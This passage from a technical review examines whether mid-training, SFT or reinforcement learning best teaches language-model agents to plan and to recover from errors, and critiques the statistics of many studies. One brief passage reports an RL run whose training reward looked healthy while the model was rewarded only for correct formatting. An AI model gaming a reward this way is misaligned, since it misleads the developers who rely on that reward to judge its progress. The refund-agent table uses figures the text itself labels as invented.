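The best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve planning comes from the same paper's artificial task. Each problem encodes a sequence of actions indirectly, and the model has to work out the actions and apply them to a starting state. The pre-training data contained a misleading cue that usually gave the action away but stopped working in the later problems. In the main run, reinforcement learning made only a few more problems solvable within 128 attempts. The gain was larger when the researchers removed the cue, reduced the number of possible actions or supplied four times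 as many training problems. Qin and colleagues warn that the task has few possible states, so new solutions are easier to find by trial and error than in real mathematics.

### Planning across rounds of search

An agent can put off part of its plan until it has more information, as in the earlier example of finding a film director's nationality. Zhai and colleagues designed pass@(k, T) to reveal this ability by varying both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds, T. If a task becomes solvable only when T rises from one to two, the second round helps in a way that extra attempts do not.

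Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it in two ways on the same 200 questions. One version learned by SFT from a single worked example per question, and the other learned by GRPO. The test included 100 questions designed to need two dependent searches, each with ten paragraphs to search, of which two were relevant. The number of these questions that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts was:

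| Searches allowed | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. The trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model on the first attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and did better only when given about four or more attempts. Mathematics experiments usually show the opposite pattern.

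The counts are too small to support a strong conclusion. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Results also changed on six problems in a mathematics test, three in each direction, although the training contained no mathematics. Adding the 100 questions that needed two independent searches strengthens the evidence. The totals are then ten gained and two lost, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. But this is one training run, and a checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 of the dependent questions instead of 81.

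The starting model may also have been able to solve some of the five questions gained through training, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. On these questions, it typically found the right first paragraph but then used it incorrectly. The paper describes the training as shifting probability among strategies the model already had.

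The table also gives little sign that the trained agent learned to plan across rounds. The starting model solved 67 of the 100 questions with a single search, so most of them did not need a second search that depended on the first. The trained agent was already four questions ahead with one search, and its lead did not grow when it could make more. Zhai and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that training did not teach the agent to chain more searches, and that the agent mainly got better at using what it found.

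The fall from 77 to 73 after SFT could also be due to chance, since SFT gained three questions and lost seven. The gap between the two trained models is more convincing, because reinforcement learning solved nine questions that SFT did not, while SFT solved only one that reinforcement learning did not. SFT also made the searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model used about 40 different sequences of searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning about 46, and the SFT model about 15.

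This is evidence that narrow demonstrations can harm planning, but these were unusually narrow. A template generated all of them from the known answers, so every one followed the same path. SFT also raised first-attempt success from 18.6% to 39.8% on the questions with independent searches. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether a base model plans its searches.

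Robots also have to keep track of a task over many steps. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *R³* that small vision-language models reasoned too shallowly to direct a robot arm. The models lost track of progress or assumed that the arm had carried out the last instruction. For arranging blocks, the researchers trained a model on a stronger model's reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. For packing groceries, they used reinforcement learning alone, and the resulting model outperformed one that imitated expert instructions without reasoning.

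This model needed no examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. But the reward compared each instruction with what an expert had chosen at that point, which gave the model the next subgoal at every step. A reward only for finishing the task would help much less with planning.

### Planning data made without running tools

Agents plan over many rounds, and recording whole attempts is expensive because every search or page visit costs money. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, avoid most of this cost by generating only the beginning of an attempt:

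1. A program collects facts from web pages and old search results and files them under the person, place or thing they concern.
2. A language model combines several facts into a difficult question. One example uses facts about Paris to ask which airline ordered equal numbers of firm and optional aircraft at an air show that the question never names.
3. A model analyses the question, plans an approach and writes the first action, such as a search query. Nothing runs the search.
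4. Another model, which can see the facts behind the question, judges whether the plan would probably find them. Rejected plans are left out of the training data.

In one check, this filter removed 43.5% of the plans and raised the share of good ones from 50% to 82%. The method relies on an observation by Su and colleagues that a good first step is associated with success at the whole task. That may hold for web research, where the opening search matters a lot, but it is less obvious for the date-parser task, where an agent has to read some code before it can make a useful plan.

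Su and colleagues also reuse recorded attempts. At each step, a model writes several alternative actions, followed in the text by the action the agent chose and its real result. The text ends with whether the whole attempt succeeded. This shows the model a choice among options, but not that the chosen option was the best, because nobody tried the others.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 300 billion tokens of such data and related text. They call this agentic continual pre-training, and in the terms used here it is mid-training. They then gave the original and the mid-trained model the same SFT, using three different sets of examples:

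| SFT examples | BrowseComp (hard web searches) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set A | 26.9% → 31.4% | 67.0% → 72.8% | 23.5% → 30.4% |
| Set B | 28.6% → 39.9% | 71.8% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 31.5% |
| Set C | 24.5% → 38.8% | 68.9% → 71.8% | 27.9% → 28.9% |

Every score rose, though the smallest GAIA gain was one question out of 103. With set A, a run on 50 billion tokens of plans and tool-free reasoning reached the same 31.4% on BrowseComp and raised the share of questions solved within three attempts from 38.0% to 49.9%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the recorded attempts, but no run isolates the effect of the plans from that of the reasoning examples or the extra facts in the text.

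Su and colleagues argue that ordinary post-training has to teach an agent new abilities and expert behaviour at the same time, and that these aims conflict. Their evidence is that the mid-trained models reach a lower loss during SFT. This is weak support, because a model that has already seen similar text would start SFT with a lower loss whether or not the aims conflicted. Across several tests, the share of tasks solved within three attempts rose by 8.0 points over 315 billion tokens, but 3.8 of those points came from the first 15 billion, an amount of data that could fit in a large SFT stage.

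Later projects found similar gains. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that mid-training a small model on agent trajectories, including planning, added over 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 4 on GAIA when the versions with and without mid-training received the same short SFT. In *TrajLong* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 5 to 12 points higher on seven tests with mid-training before SFT than with SFT alone.

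Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the largest of these experiments (*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 2026). Their data is mostly natural records of software work, such as whole repositories and proposed changes, with 10% agent trajectories. After training on 500 billion tokens of this data and then SFT, the smaller of their two models solved 64.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.7% after the same SFT without the added data. On another set of repairs, the share of attempts that ran out of context fell from 4.1% to 0.6%, which may mean the agent wandered less. The larger model's score rose from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, but fell slightly on two other tests.

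In a shorter trial, Singhal and colleagues removed the trajectories. The natural data alone added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 3.8 points for the full mix. Training on records of finished software work seems to teach an agent much less than training on trajectories of agents doing the work. The trajectories also include testing and recovery from failures, so the gain can't be credited to planning alone. Singhal and colleagues did not try using the same tokens in a longer SFT stage, so their result shows that the data helps, but not that it has to come early.

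### Planning compared with recovery

One study measured both behaviours in the same models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* compared base and post-trained versions of two models on real software repairs. It has no direct measure of planning, but choosing exactly the files that the correct repair changes comes fairly close. For recovery, it counted how often the agent made a valid new edit after a failed test:

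| Model | Chose exactly the right files, base → post-trained | Edited again after a failed test, base → post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 44.9% → 61.1% | 31.8% → 63.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 57.4% → 72.1% | 28.3% → 57.3% |

The base models chose the right files about three-quarters as often as the post-trained ones, but edited again after a failed test half as often. On these figures, premise 3 fits recovery better than planning. However, the comparison overstates how well the base models plan, because each of their attempts began with three steps taken from another model's attempt, which could point to relevant files. The post-trained models also worked under a different procedure.

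A plausible reason for the difference is that finished code rarely shows failed attempts but does show the results of its author's planning, such as a shared function in a sensible place.

Planning probably depends on the base model more than recovery does. A base model usually has some ability to plan, but post-training has more trouble improving planning than recovery. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, a small set of examples taught Llama to backtrack, but later reinforcement learning made it set subgoals less often. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning improved execution much more than the choice of method. Both experiments used small models on problems with short answers, so this difference between planning and recovery may not hold for large agents.

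A plan also requires knowledge of the task, which takes far more data to teach than the habit of trying again. Agents can make up for some missing knowledge by looking things up. In the date-parser task, one search will show that billing uses the parser, so the agent only has to expect that other code might use it and search before editing.

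## Experiments that compare earlier and later training

Premise 4 of the argument is that earlier training teaches planning and recovery more efficiently. A fair test would train one model on a set of examples before post-training and another on the same examples during SFT, then give both the same reinforcement learning. Few published comparisons do this. Most compare a mid-trained model with one that went straight to reinforcement learning. The mid-training usually also added new data, and often knowledge from a stronger model, so a better result could come from the data, the stronger model or the timing.

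### Synthetic problems with a known training history

The most controlled study is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. In it, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. Their program works like this:

1. It draws a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and picks one as the question.
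2. It counts the arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer. This number sets the difficulty.
3. It turns the network into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals. The same network can appear in any of the three.
4. After a model answers, it compares every step with the network. An answer counts only if each quantity has the right value and comes from the right earlier quantities.

The last step removes the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret in other experiments.

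In the first experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model could solve nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to one range of difficulty at a time. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, it improved first attempts but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, with gains both on problems of that length and on longer ones the model had not been trained on. Training only on easy problems, or directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations, produced much smaller gains.

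Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". This idea helps explain why reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@256 on MATH500, where the base model already solved nearly every problem, but expanded what a model could do with nested string functions.

They also varied how many of the harder problems were in the pre-training data. Models pre-trained on more of these problems performed better both before and after reinforcement learning, but improved less from it. A large gain from reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that the base model was good.

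Another experiment tested how much of a topic a model must see in pre-training before reinforcement learning can build on it. The pre-training data included problems of every difficulty for one kind of story, but only two-operation problems for a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every difficulty. The model did not learn to solve harder problems of the second kind when that kind made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, but it did when the share was 1%, even for problems with 20 operations.

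This looks like good evidence for premise 4, but it doesn't establish whether the simple examples' share of the pre-training data matters or the number of tokens. One per cent of the pre-training data in this experiment was 100 million tokens, a thousandth of one Olmo 3 mid-training run. One per cent of Olmo 3's pre-training data would be 55 billion tokens, more than half of a mid-training run. Zhang and colleagues did not try adding the simple examples after pre-training, so the experiment shows only that the model needed them before reinforcement learning.

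The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. When the rare stories included problems of every length, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even when reinforcement learning used none of those stories. If recovery works the same way, a few examples of complete repairs might help more than many partial ones.

### Mid-training and reinforcement learning at equal compute

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training costs about 6P operations per token. Reinforcement learning costs 2P to generate the token, 2P to run the reference model for the KL penalty and 6P for the update, or 10P in total. With N problems, r attempts at each and L tokens per attempt, it therefore costs as much as

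T = (10/6) × N × r × L

tokens of mid-training. One step with 1,024 problems, six attempts and 2,048 tokens is equivalent to about 21 million tokens.

Both stages mostly used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The best division depended on the goal:

| Goal | Best share of compute for reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| First attempts at problems with 11 to 14 operations | 20% |
| First attempts at problems with 15 to 20 operations | 80% |
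| Solving those harder problems within 128 attempts, with a budget of 4.2 billion tokens | 80% |
| The same, with 8.4 billion tokens or more | 100% |

In the main result, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. However, the last row of the table shows that with enough compute, the model without mid-training solved the largest number of hard problems within 128 attempts. The formula also counts every attempt at its maximum length, which probably overstates the compute used by reinforcement learning and so favours mid-training.

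In addition, mid-training gave the model complete worked solutions, while reinforcement learning only graded the model's own attempts. The experiment therefore compares demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Mid-training consisted of next-token prediction on selected solutions immediately before reinforcement learning, so a developer could just as well call it SFT.

### One recipe on Qwen and Llama

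*OctoThinker* applied one reinforcement learning recipe to two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen improved on easy and hard mathematics tests, and its answers gradually grew longer. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It typically wrote the box for the final answer first, then repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

The researchers then mid-trained Llama on several data mixes, using 20 billion tokens for each, and repeated the reinforcement learning. One well-filtered collection of mathematical web pages helped a lot, but with another the model hardly improved and fell into the same repetition. When long worked solutions, which can include backtracking, made up a tenth of the mix, the model improved much further, but reinforcement learning became unstable. To stabilize it, the researchers changed the prompt and raised the length limit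 in stages, so the post-training settings mattered too.

Test scores before reinforcement learning were a poor guide to scores after it. Checkpoints from 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion tokens in one of three mixes. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the mix with long reasoning traces averaged 23.5% on four main tests, compared with 25.5% and 27.3% for the models trained on the other two mixes. After reinforcement learning, it was slightly ahead of both and about level with Qwen2.5-3B.

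So training on the right data before reinforcement learning can make a failing run succeed. But nearly a third of the successful mix was long reasoning traces, many of them from DeepSeek's models, and the paper leaves training without such traces to future work. It also doesn't compare this approach with training Llama on the same traces during SFT. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, a short SFT stage was enough for the same Llama model to match Qwen on Countdown. Countdown needs little mathematical knowledge, so Llama may have needed the billions of tokens to learn mathematics and far fewer to learn to backtrack.

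### Mid-training across model families

The widest comparison comes from IBM. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, mid-trained seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each. The data combined general web text with mathematics, code and science, including reasoning traces. These are the average scores on code, mathematics and science for three of the models, with the best reinforcement learning mix for each:

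| Model | Base | After mid-training | After mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to four base models without mid-training. Three of them stayed near zero on AIME. Granite scored about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 points lower in code than it did with mid-training.

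This comparison was unfair to the base models. To choose the mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem from the mid-trained Granite model and kept the problems it solved exactly once. Those problems were hard but solvable for the mid-trained model and probably much too hard for the base models, which would then have had few successes to learn from. In a fair comparison, the researchers would have chosen problems separately for each starting model.

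The low base scores also make mid-training seem to have taught more than it did. Runwal and colleagues report that the Llama base model scores 6.5% on MATH500, but *OctoThinker* measured 20.8% for the same model with four worked examples in the prompt. Some of the gain from mid-training must therefore come from learning how to answer a question.

The choice of data mattered more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Granite scored 35.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, when neither stage contained science. Adding science problems to reinforcement learning raised this to 35.7%, while adding science to mid-training raised it to 52.9%. But the mid-training science data consisted of worked reasoning, so the model again received more information at that stage.

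One experiment did vary the timing directly. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter Granite model the same mid-training from three different checkpoints:

| Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate phase of pre-training | 9.4% | 65.9% | 7.1% | 19.5% |
| Last phase before training on long documents | 10.0% | 61.7% | 7.9% | 17.9% |
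| After training on long documents | 23.6% | 77.4% | 10.4% | 25.9% |

The latest start scored best on all four tests, although a second programming test gave the opposite result. However, the models with earlier mid-training never received the rest of their pre-training. The final checkpoint scored 16.1% on AIME 2024 before any mid-training, already higher than the scores in the first two rows. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that the better starting model may explain the result. Even so, their experiment does not support the idea that the same examples work better the earlier a model sees them.

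Mid-training also made one Granite model worse at retrieving information from very long texts, which matters for agents because they often work with long histories. Its score fell from 59.1 to 6.5 after training on short passages. Merging its weights with the base model's and training it on long texts again raised the score only to 42.2.

### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

Developers could also move reinforcement learning to an earlier stage. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, without training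 on the worked solutions used in SFT.

The pre-training text was unusually helpful because a fifth of it was high-quality mathematics. Before 10 billion tokens, success also depended on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs. A developer could not have detected one of the failed runs from the reward on training problems alone, since it rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run. On held-out problems, the reward in that failed run came only from correct formatting.

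On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A model four times as large had the same difficulty. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pre-training narrowed the gap, but over a billion of those tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems. Bansal and colleagues did not test training on the same tokens after pre-training.

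They also found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint raised pass@32, while reinforcement learning after SFT slightly lowered it. They conclude that SFT causes the sharpening found in other studies. But SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably, and by 10 billion tokens the two routes produced about the same results on GSM8K. The order of the stages seems to affect which stage produces the gain more than it affects the final result.

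There is better evidence for another argument in favour of early training, which is that mid-training can limit the loss of general abilities by mixing new examples with varied text. SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. With a mix of this kind in mid-training, the larger Granite model in Runwal and colleagues' study kept its average on one set of general tests, but the study's largest model lost more than five points. A developer could also add general text to SFT, which Bansal and colleagues did not test.

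Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work early, but they never resumed pre-training afterwards to test whether this improved the final model. Checkpoints that solved more problems before reinforcement learning generally also solved more after it, which is a reason to delay it.

### Thinking mid-training

Other methods add reasoning to ordinary text. In *RLP* (2025), for example, a model reasons about the next token before predicting it, and reinforcement learning trains that reasoning. The method behind Barnes's argument is thinking mid-training, from Tan and colleagues at Meta:

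1. A teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, reads passages of web and mathematical text and inserts short thoughts between the sentences, leaving the original words in place.
2. The student, Llama-3-8B, learns to predict both the original text and the thoughts.
3. The student reads the start of a new passage, writes its own thought and predicts how the passage continues. The teacher compares this prediction with the real continuation and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
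4. The student goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Suppose a passage reads, "The shop sold 40 of its 65 lamps. After a delivery of 30, it had 55." At step 1, the teacher might insert "65 − 40 leaves 25, and 30 more makes 55" before the last clause. At step 3, the student has to write a similar thought itself. The teacher scores only the continuation, so a useless thought earns a reward if the model predicts the continuation correctly anyway.

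The student's average scores on five reasoning tests, measured after step 4, were:

| Training before step 4 | Tokens | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 10.5 billion | 16.5% |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts | 10.5 billion | 34.8% |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts, then reinforcement learning on the student's own | 11 billion | 38.4% |

The second row shows that extra text alone does not explain the gain. But over four-fifths of the improvement from the second row to the last came from imitating a much larger model. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of the teacher, Tan and colleagues would have needed to train another student model on the same teacher's solutions during SFT.

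The student in the first row also scored much lower than it could have. It solved only 21.7% of GSM8K problems after reinforcement learning, while *OctoThinker* measured 55.1% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B base model with eight worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The threefold gain over this student therefore overstates how much new reasoning the model learned from thinking mid-training.

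Tan and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model. Its average score on the same five tests fell from 59.0% to 42.9% after it learned to imitate the thoughts, then rose to 59.5% after the reinforcement learning at step 3, a net gain of only 0.5 points. The method may help mainly when a base model has seen little written reasoning. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning adds less when pre-training already covers the task.

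### Barnes's experiment

Barnes tried a small version of the Meta work on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a 600-million-parameter model. One copy first went through an extra stage of continued pre-training, in which it wrote 16 continuations of each passage. A larger Qwen model compared the continuations with one another and with the original text, and training favoured the best over the worst. A second copy skipped this stage. Both copies then learned from the same passages with inserted thoughts and went through reinforcement learning on their own thoughts.

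Immediately after the extra stage, a judge preferred the trained model's continuation to the original base model's on 81 of 128 new passages, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. After both copies had gone through one further stage, in which they learned from the inserted thoughts, the same kind of comparison ended in a 64–64 tie.

Reinforcement learning then raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.088 to 0.094 for the copy without the extra stage and from 0.091 to 0.098 for the copy with it. Results on four reasoning tests were mixed. For the copy with the extra stage, the average share of correct attempts fell from 17.5% to 16.6%. That copy solved 51.2% of problems at least once in eight attempts, the highest share in the experiment. However, one of the tests, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question, so random guessing would solve about 90% of its questions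 within eight attempts.

Barnes also replaced the model's thoughts with others and measured how often the continuation still earned the reward:

| Version | Own thought | Teacher's thought | Blank or generic thought, whichever did better | Unrelated thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted thoughts only | 2.3% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 11.7% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
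| Extra stage, then inserted thoughts | 1.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

Unrelated thoughts usually did worst, which suggests that the content of a thought affects what the model writes next. But in every version, either a blank or a generic thought worked better than the model's own. This comparison somewhat favours the controls because it uses the better of the two. The counts are also small. If this test also used 128 passages, 3.9% is five successes and 5.5% is seven.

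When the last version wrote 16 thoughts per passage, at least one led to a rewarded continuation on 37.5% of passages. Barnes takes this as a sign that the model sometimes produces useful thoughts but can't yet do so reliably. However, repeated attempts could explain the result without any useful thoughts, since 16 independent attempts with a 3.9% chance each would succeed at least once 47% of the time.

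The experiment doesn't support Barnes's argument for shaping planning and recovery earlier, because it didn't train or test either behaviour, included no agentic post-training, and didn't compare the same training at an earlier and a later stage. Barnes acknowledges most of these limits and presents the experiment as a test of whether the method can work at all in a small model. On that question, the result is positive for continuations and weak for thoughts.

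### Separating timing from data and teaching

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) includes the SFT comparison that several of these studies lack. After SFT on 350,000 examples, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved almost no AIME 2024 problems. Training on 100 billion tokens of thought-augmented text before the same SFT raised its score by about 15 points. This is evidence that an ordinary SFT stage can be too small to teach hard reasoning. It is weak evidence about timing because the earlier stage used far more data. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, the SFT set would have totaled only 3.5 billion tokens.

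Agentic continual pre-training has the same problem, since Su and colleagues also added a large amount of data that was not used to train the comparison model. Ye and colleagues' work on error correction is still the closest to a fair test of timing. Teaching corrections late worked but took twice as many tokens in total. This supports the part of premise 4 about how much training is needed, at least for a small model with no earlier training on corrections.

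The use of teachers also weakens the argument that post-training can only refine what a base model already does. The model that wrote the thoughts for Tan and colleagues had itself been through post-training, as had the DeepSeek models behind many of *OctoThinker*'s traces. If those models learned to reason this way mainly during post-training, then early training gives the next base model something that post-training first produced. That may still be an efficient way to build the next model.

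## Deciding when to train for planning and recovery

The published comparisons don't settle when to train a model for planning and recovery, but a developer can learn a lot about a particular model by testing it first.

### Measuring the model first

Qu proposes making these measurements before post-training:

1. Collect correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and break each one into steps.
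2. Let the model attempt each task many times without help and estimate pass@K, where K is the largest number of attempts the developer can afford. Read some of the successes to check that they aren't lucky guesses.
3. Test each primitive alone. Give the model the correct intermediate state, tell it which operation to perform, and record how often it succeeds. Primitive coverage is the lowest of these success rates, since one unreliable step can spoil a whole solution.
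4. Draw a handoff curve. Give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measure H(t), the share of attempts that finish the task from there. H(0) is the success rate without help.

A large gap, H(t) − H(0), suggests a composition problem, because the model can finish a solution that it can't put together by itself. The gap alone doesn't establish this, since the supplied steps may include one that the model can't carry out. For example, a model that can't interpret error messages would also do much better if given the diagnosis. The tests of single primitives distinguish these cases.

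Qu recommends judging pass@K against the number of attempts that training will use. The tasks used to measure it should also come from the training set, because Qu's test problems did not include the few tasks that Gemma could solve.

Qu gives no rule for choosing the cut-offs between high and low scores, reports no handoff curves for the three small models, and has not tried the procedure on real agent tasks.

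### A failed refund

Suppose a customer-service agent has to refund a damaged lamp. It calls the refund tool with the order number, and the tool returns "refund rejected: ambiguous order". To recover, the agent has to:

1. work out that the order was sent in more than one shipment;
2. look up the order;
3. find the shipment that contained the lamp and repeat the call with its number.

The developer prepares 500 training tasks that start just after a failed call like this one, and lets the agent make 64 attempts at each. Here are invented results for three different agents:

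| Measurement (invented figures) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovers without help, H(0) | 4% | none of 32,000 attempts | none of 32,000 attempts |
| Explains the error when asked | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Looks up the order when told to | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Writes the corrected call when given the order record | 90% | 88% | 9% |
| Recovers when given the explanation, H(1) | 7% | 2% | 0% |
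| Recovers when given the explanation and the lookup, H(2) | 86% | 80% | 8% |

Agent A, which averages a 4% success rate, is ready for reinforcement learning. If every task is equally hard for it, 28% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. The developer should check the success rate on each task, because an agent that always succeeded on 20 tasks and never on the other 480 would also average 4% but would learn nothing from GRPO.

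Agent B has a composition problem. If it chained the three steps as reliably as it performs them alone, it would recover 77% of the time (0.92 × 0.95 × 0.88). The jump from H(1) to H(2) suggests that it rarely decides to look up the order. A few demonstrations of complete recoveries might fix this. The developer could also start some training attempts just after the explanation, where the agent succeeds 2% of the time and about 15% of groups would contain a success. Starting after the lookup would produce more successes, but the agent wouldn't practice deciding to look up the order.

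Agent C can't write the corrected call even when given the order record, so it has to learn how orders and shipments are related. This is a reason to use mid-training or distillation, though ordinary SFT might be enough for such a narrow skill.

Even with zero successes in 32,000 attempts, agent B's true success rate could be as high as about 0.009%. Reinforcement learning might therefore eventually work for agent B without help, but trying it would be a slow way to find out.

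Before training any of them, the developer should check how the surrounding software reports the failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) studies how the way an error is reported affects whether an agent retries the call, fixes it or stops. It notes that one Google framework can retry a failed tool up to three times and add guidance for the model. If a clearer error message lets agent B recover, the developer may not need to train it.

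### Matching the training to the result

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a model much like agent A. After a failed tool call, the model went on to succeed only about 20% of the time. The paper's method adds an error message to each failed attempt and samples several new attempts from that point, which GRPO then compares with one another. This raised the recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. Training used only 630 examples and a single machine with eight processors. Some of the error messages came from a model that had seen the correct call, so they could have contained hints, but human reviewers found that 96% did not give the answer away.

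For an agent like B, the number of demonstrations needed probably depends on the length of the task. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch to make a target item by combining ingredients according to invented recipes. Models trained only on tasks of one to five steps solved 93% of such tasks within eight attempts, but 0.8% of tasks with six to eight steps. Adding 5% of the available six-to-eight-step examples to the training data raised the latter figure to 52%. For tasks of nine or more steps, adding 5% of the available examples gave 11% success, and adding half of them gave 79%. A few demonstrations may therefore be enough for a short recovery but not for a long plan. All the examples were part of the models' initial training, so the experiment does not test whether they would work as well in SFT.

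The demonstrations should also vary. Bansal and colleagues used one worked solution per problem for SFT in most of their experiments. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. For agent B, varied demonstrations would show several ways to recover from the same error.

An agent like C is harder to help late in training. Men and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, in which the student makes its own attempts and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities at each token. Distillation taught general planning habits under a wider range of conditions than GRPO did. But when the teacher relied on recipes the student had never learned, distillation could damage the student's existing knowledge without fully replacing it. This is some evidence that missing knowledge is harder to add in post-training than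 a missing habit, although they did not compare distillation with adding the same recipes in mid-training.

### What predicts the result of reinforcement learning

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the best test score and apply reinforcement learning to it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that the best-scoring checkpoint can be the wrong choice. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million processor-hours, and compared scores before and after GRPO.

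The SFT score was particularly misleading in two cases. Training for eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score than training for two, but a worse result after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples also raised the score quickly, but the models then gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on randomly chosen examples. This is likely because both kinds of training make a model more reliable at solutions it finds easy but leave it fewer alternatives to explore.

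Pass@64 was a better guide. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the final score, where 1 means that the measure put the checkpoints in exactly the right order:

| What varied between checkpoints | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@64 after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
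| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out SFT examples was nearly as good when models differed only in the number of training examples and passes over them. This loss rises when a model has seen the same examples too often. It can't be used to rank models trained on different datasets, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding checkpoints that have both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

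Pass@1 was still informative, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found that in chess, ordinary test performance after SFT was one of several measures that predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Large-k pass rates may help most in choosing between checkpoints with similar pass@1. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found this pattern in robot control, but large-k pass rates did not correctly rank much earlier checkpoints with lower pass@1. The best choice among those earlier checkpoints could depend on the task and on how much reinforcement learning followed.

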